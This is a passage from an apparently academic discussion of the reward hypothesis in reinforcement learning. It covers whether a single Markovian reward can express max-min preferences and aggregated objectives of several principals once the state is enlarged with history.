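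A max-min rule for expected benefits violates independence, and recording past events cannot fix this, because the rule also depends on what might have happened. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* notes that an agent with a scalar reward always has a best policy that does not randomise, whereas a goal with constraints may require randomising. A single reward can express the max-min rule's preference for a coin toss only if the designer follows Broome's suggestion and counts the toss as part of the outcome.

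Critics of the reward hypothesis can reply that its defenders concede the point by enlarging the state. If designers may add anything to the state, they can add the entire history, and then every objective that assigns a number to each history has a Markovian reward. On this reading, the hypothesis excludes very little, and much of the description of the goal has moved from the reward to the state. Pitis adds that a state description may be good enough for each objective alone but not for their combination. He concludes that his theorem pushes the hypothesis "to its limits".

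The reply is strongest when the alternative is adding whole histories to the state. With two possible actions a day, there are about a billion sequences of actions after 30 days, whereas Alice's and Bob's weights need only two numbers. The enlarged state is therefore useful, but it does not fully answer the critics, because the designer still cannot build the group's reward from the principals' rewards and the original state alone. The theorems about beliefs and discounting do not refute the hypothesis if it allows a reward to depend on anything the agent can record, but the hypothesis is false if the reward may depend only on the state that was sufficient for each principal separately.
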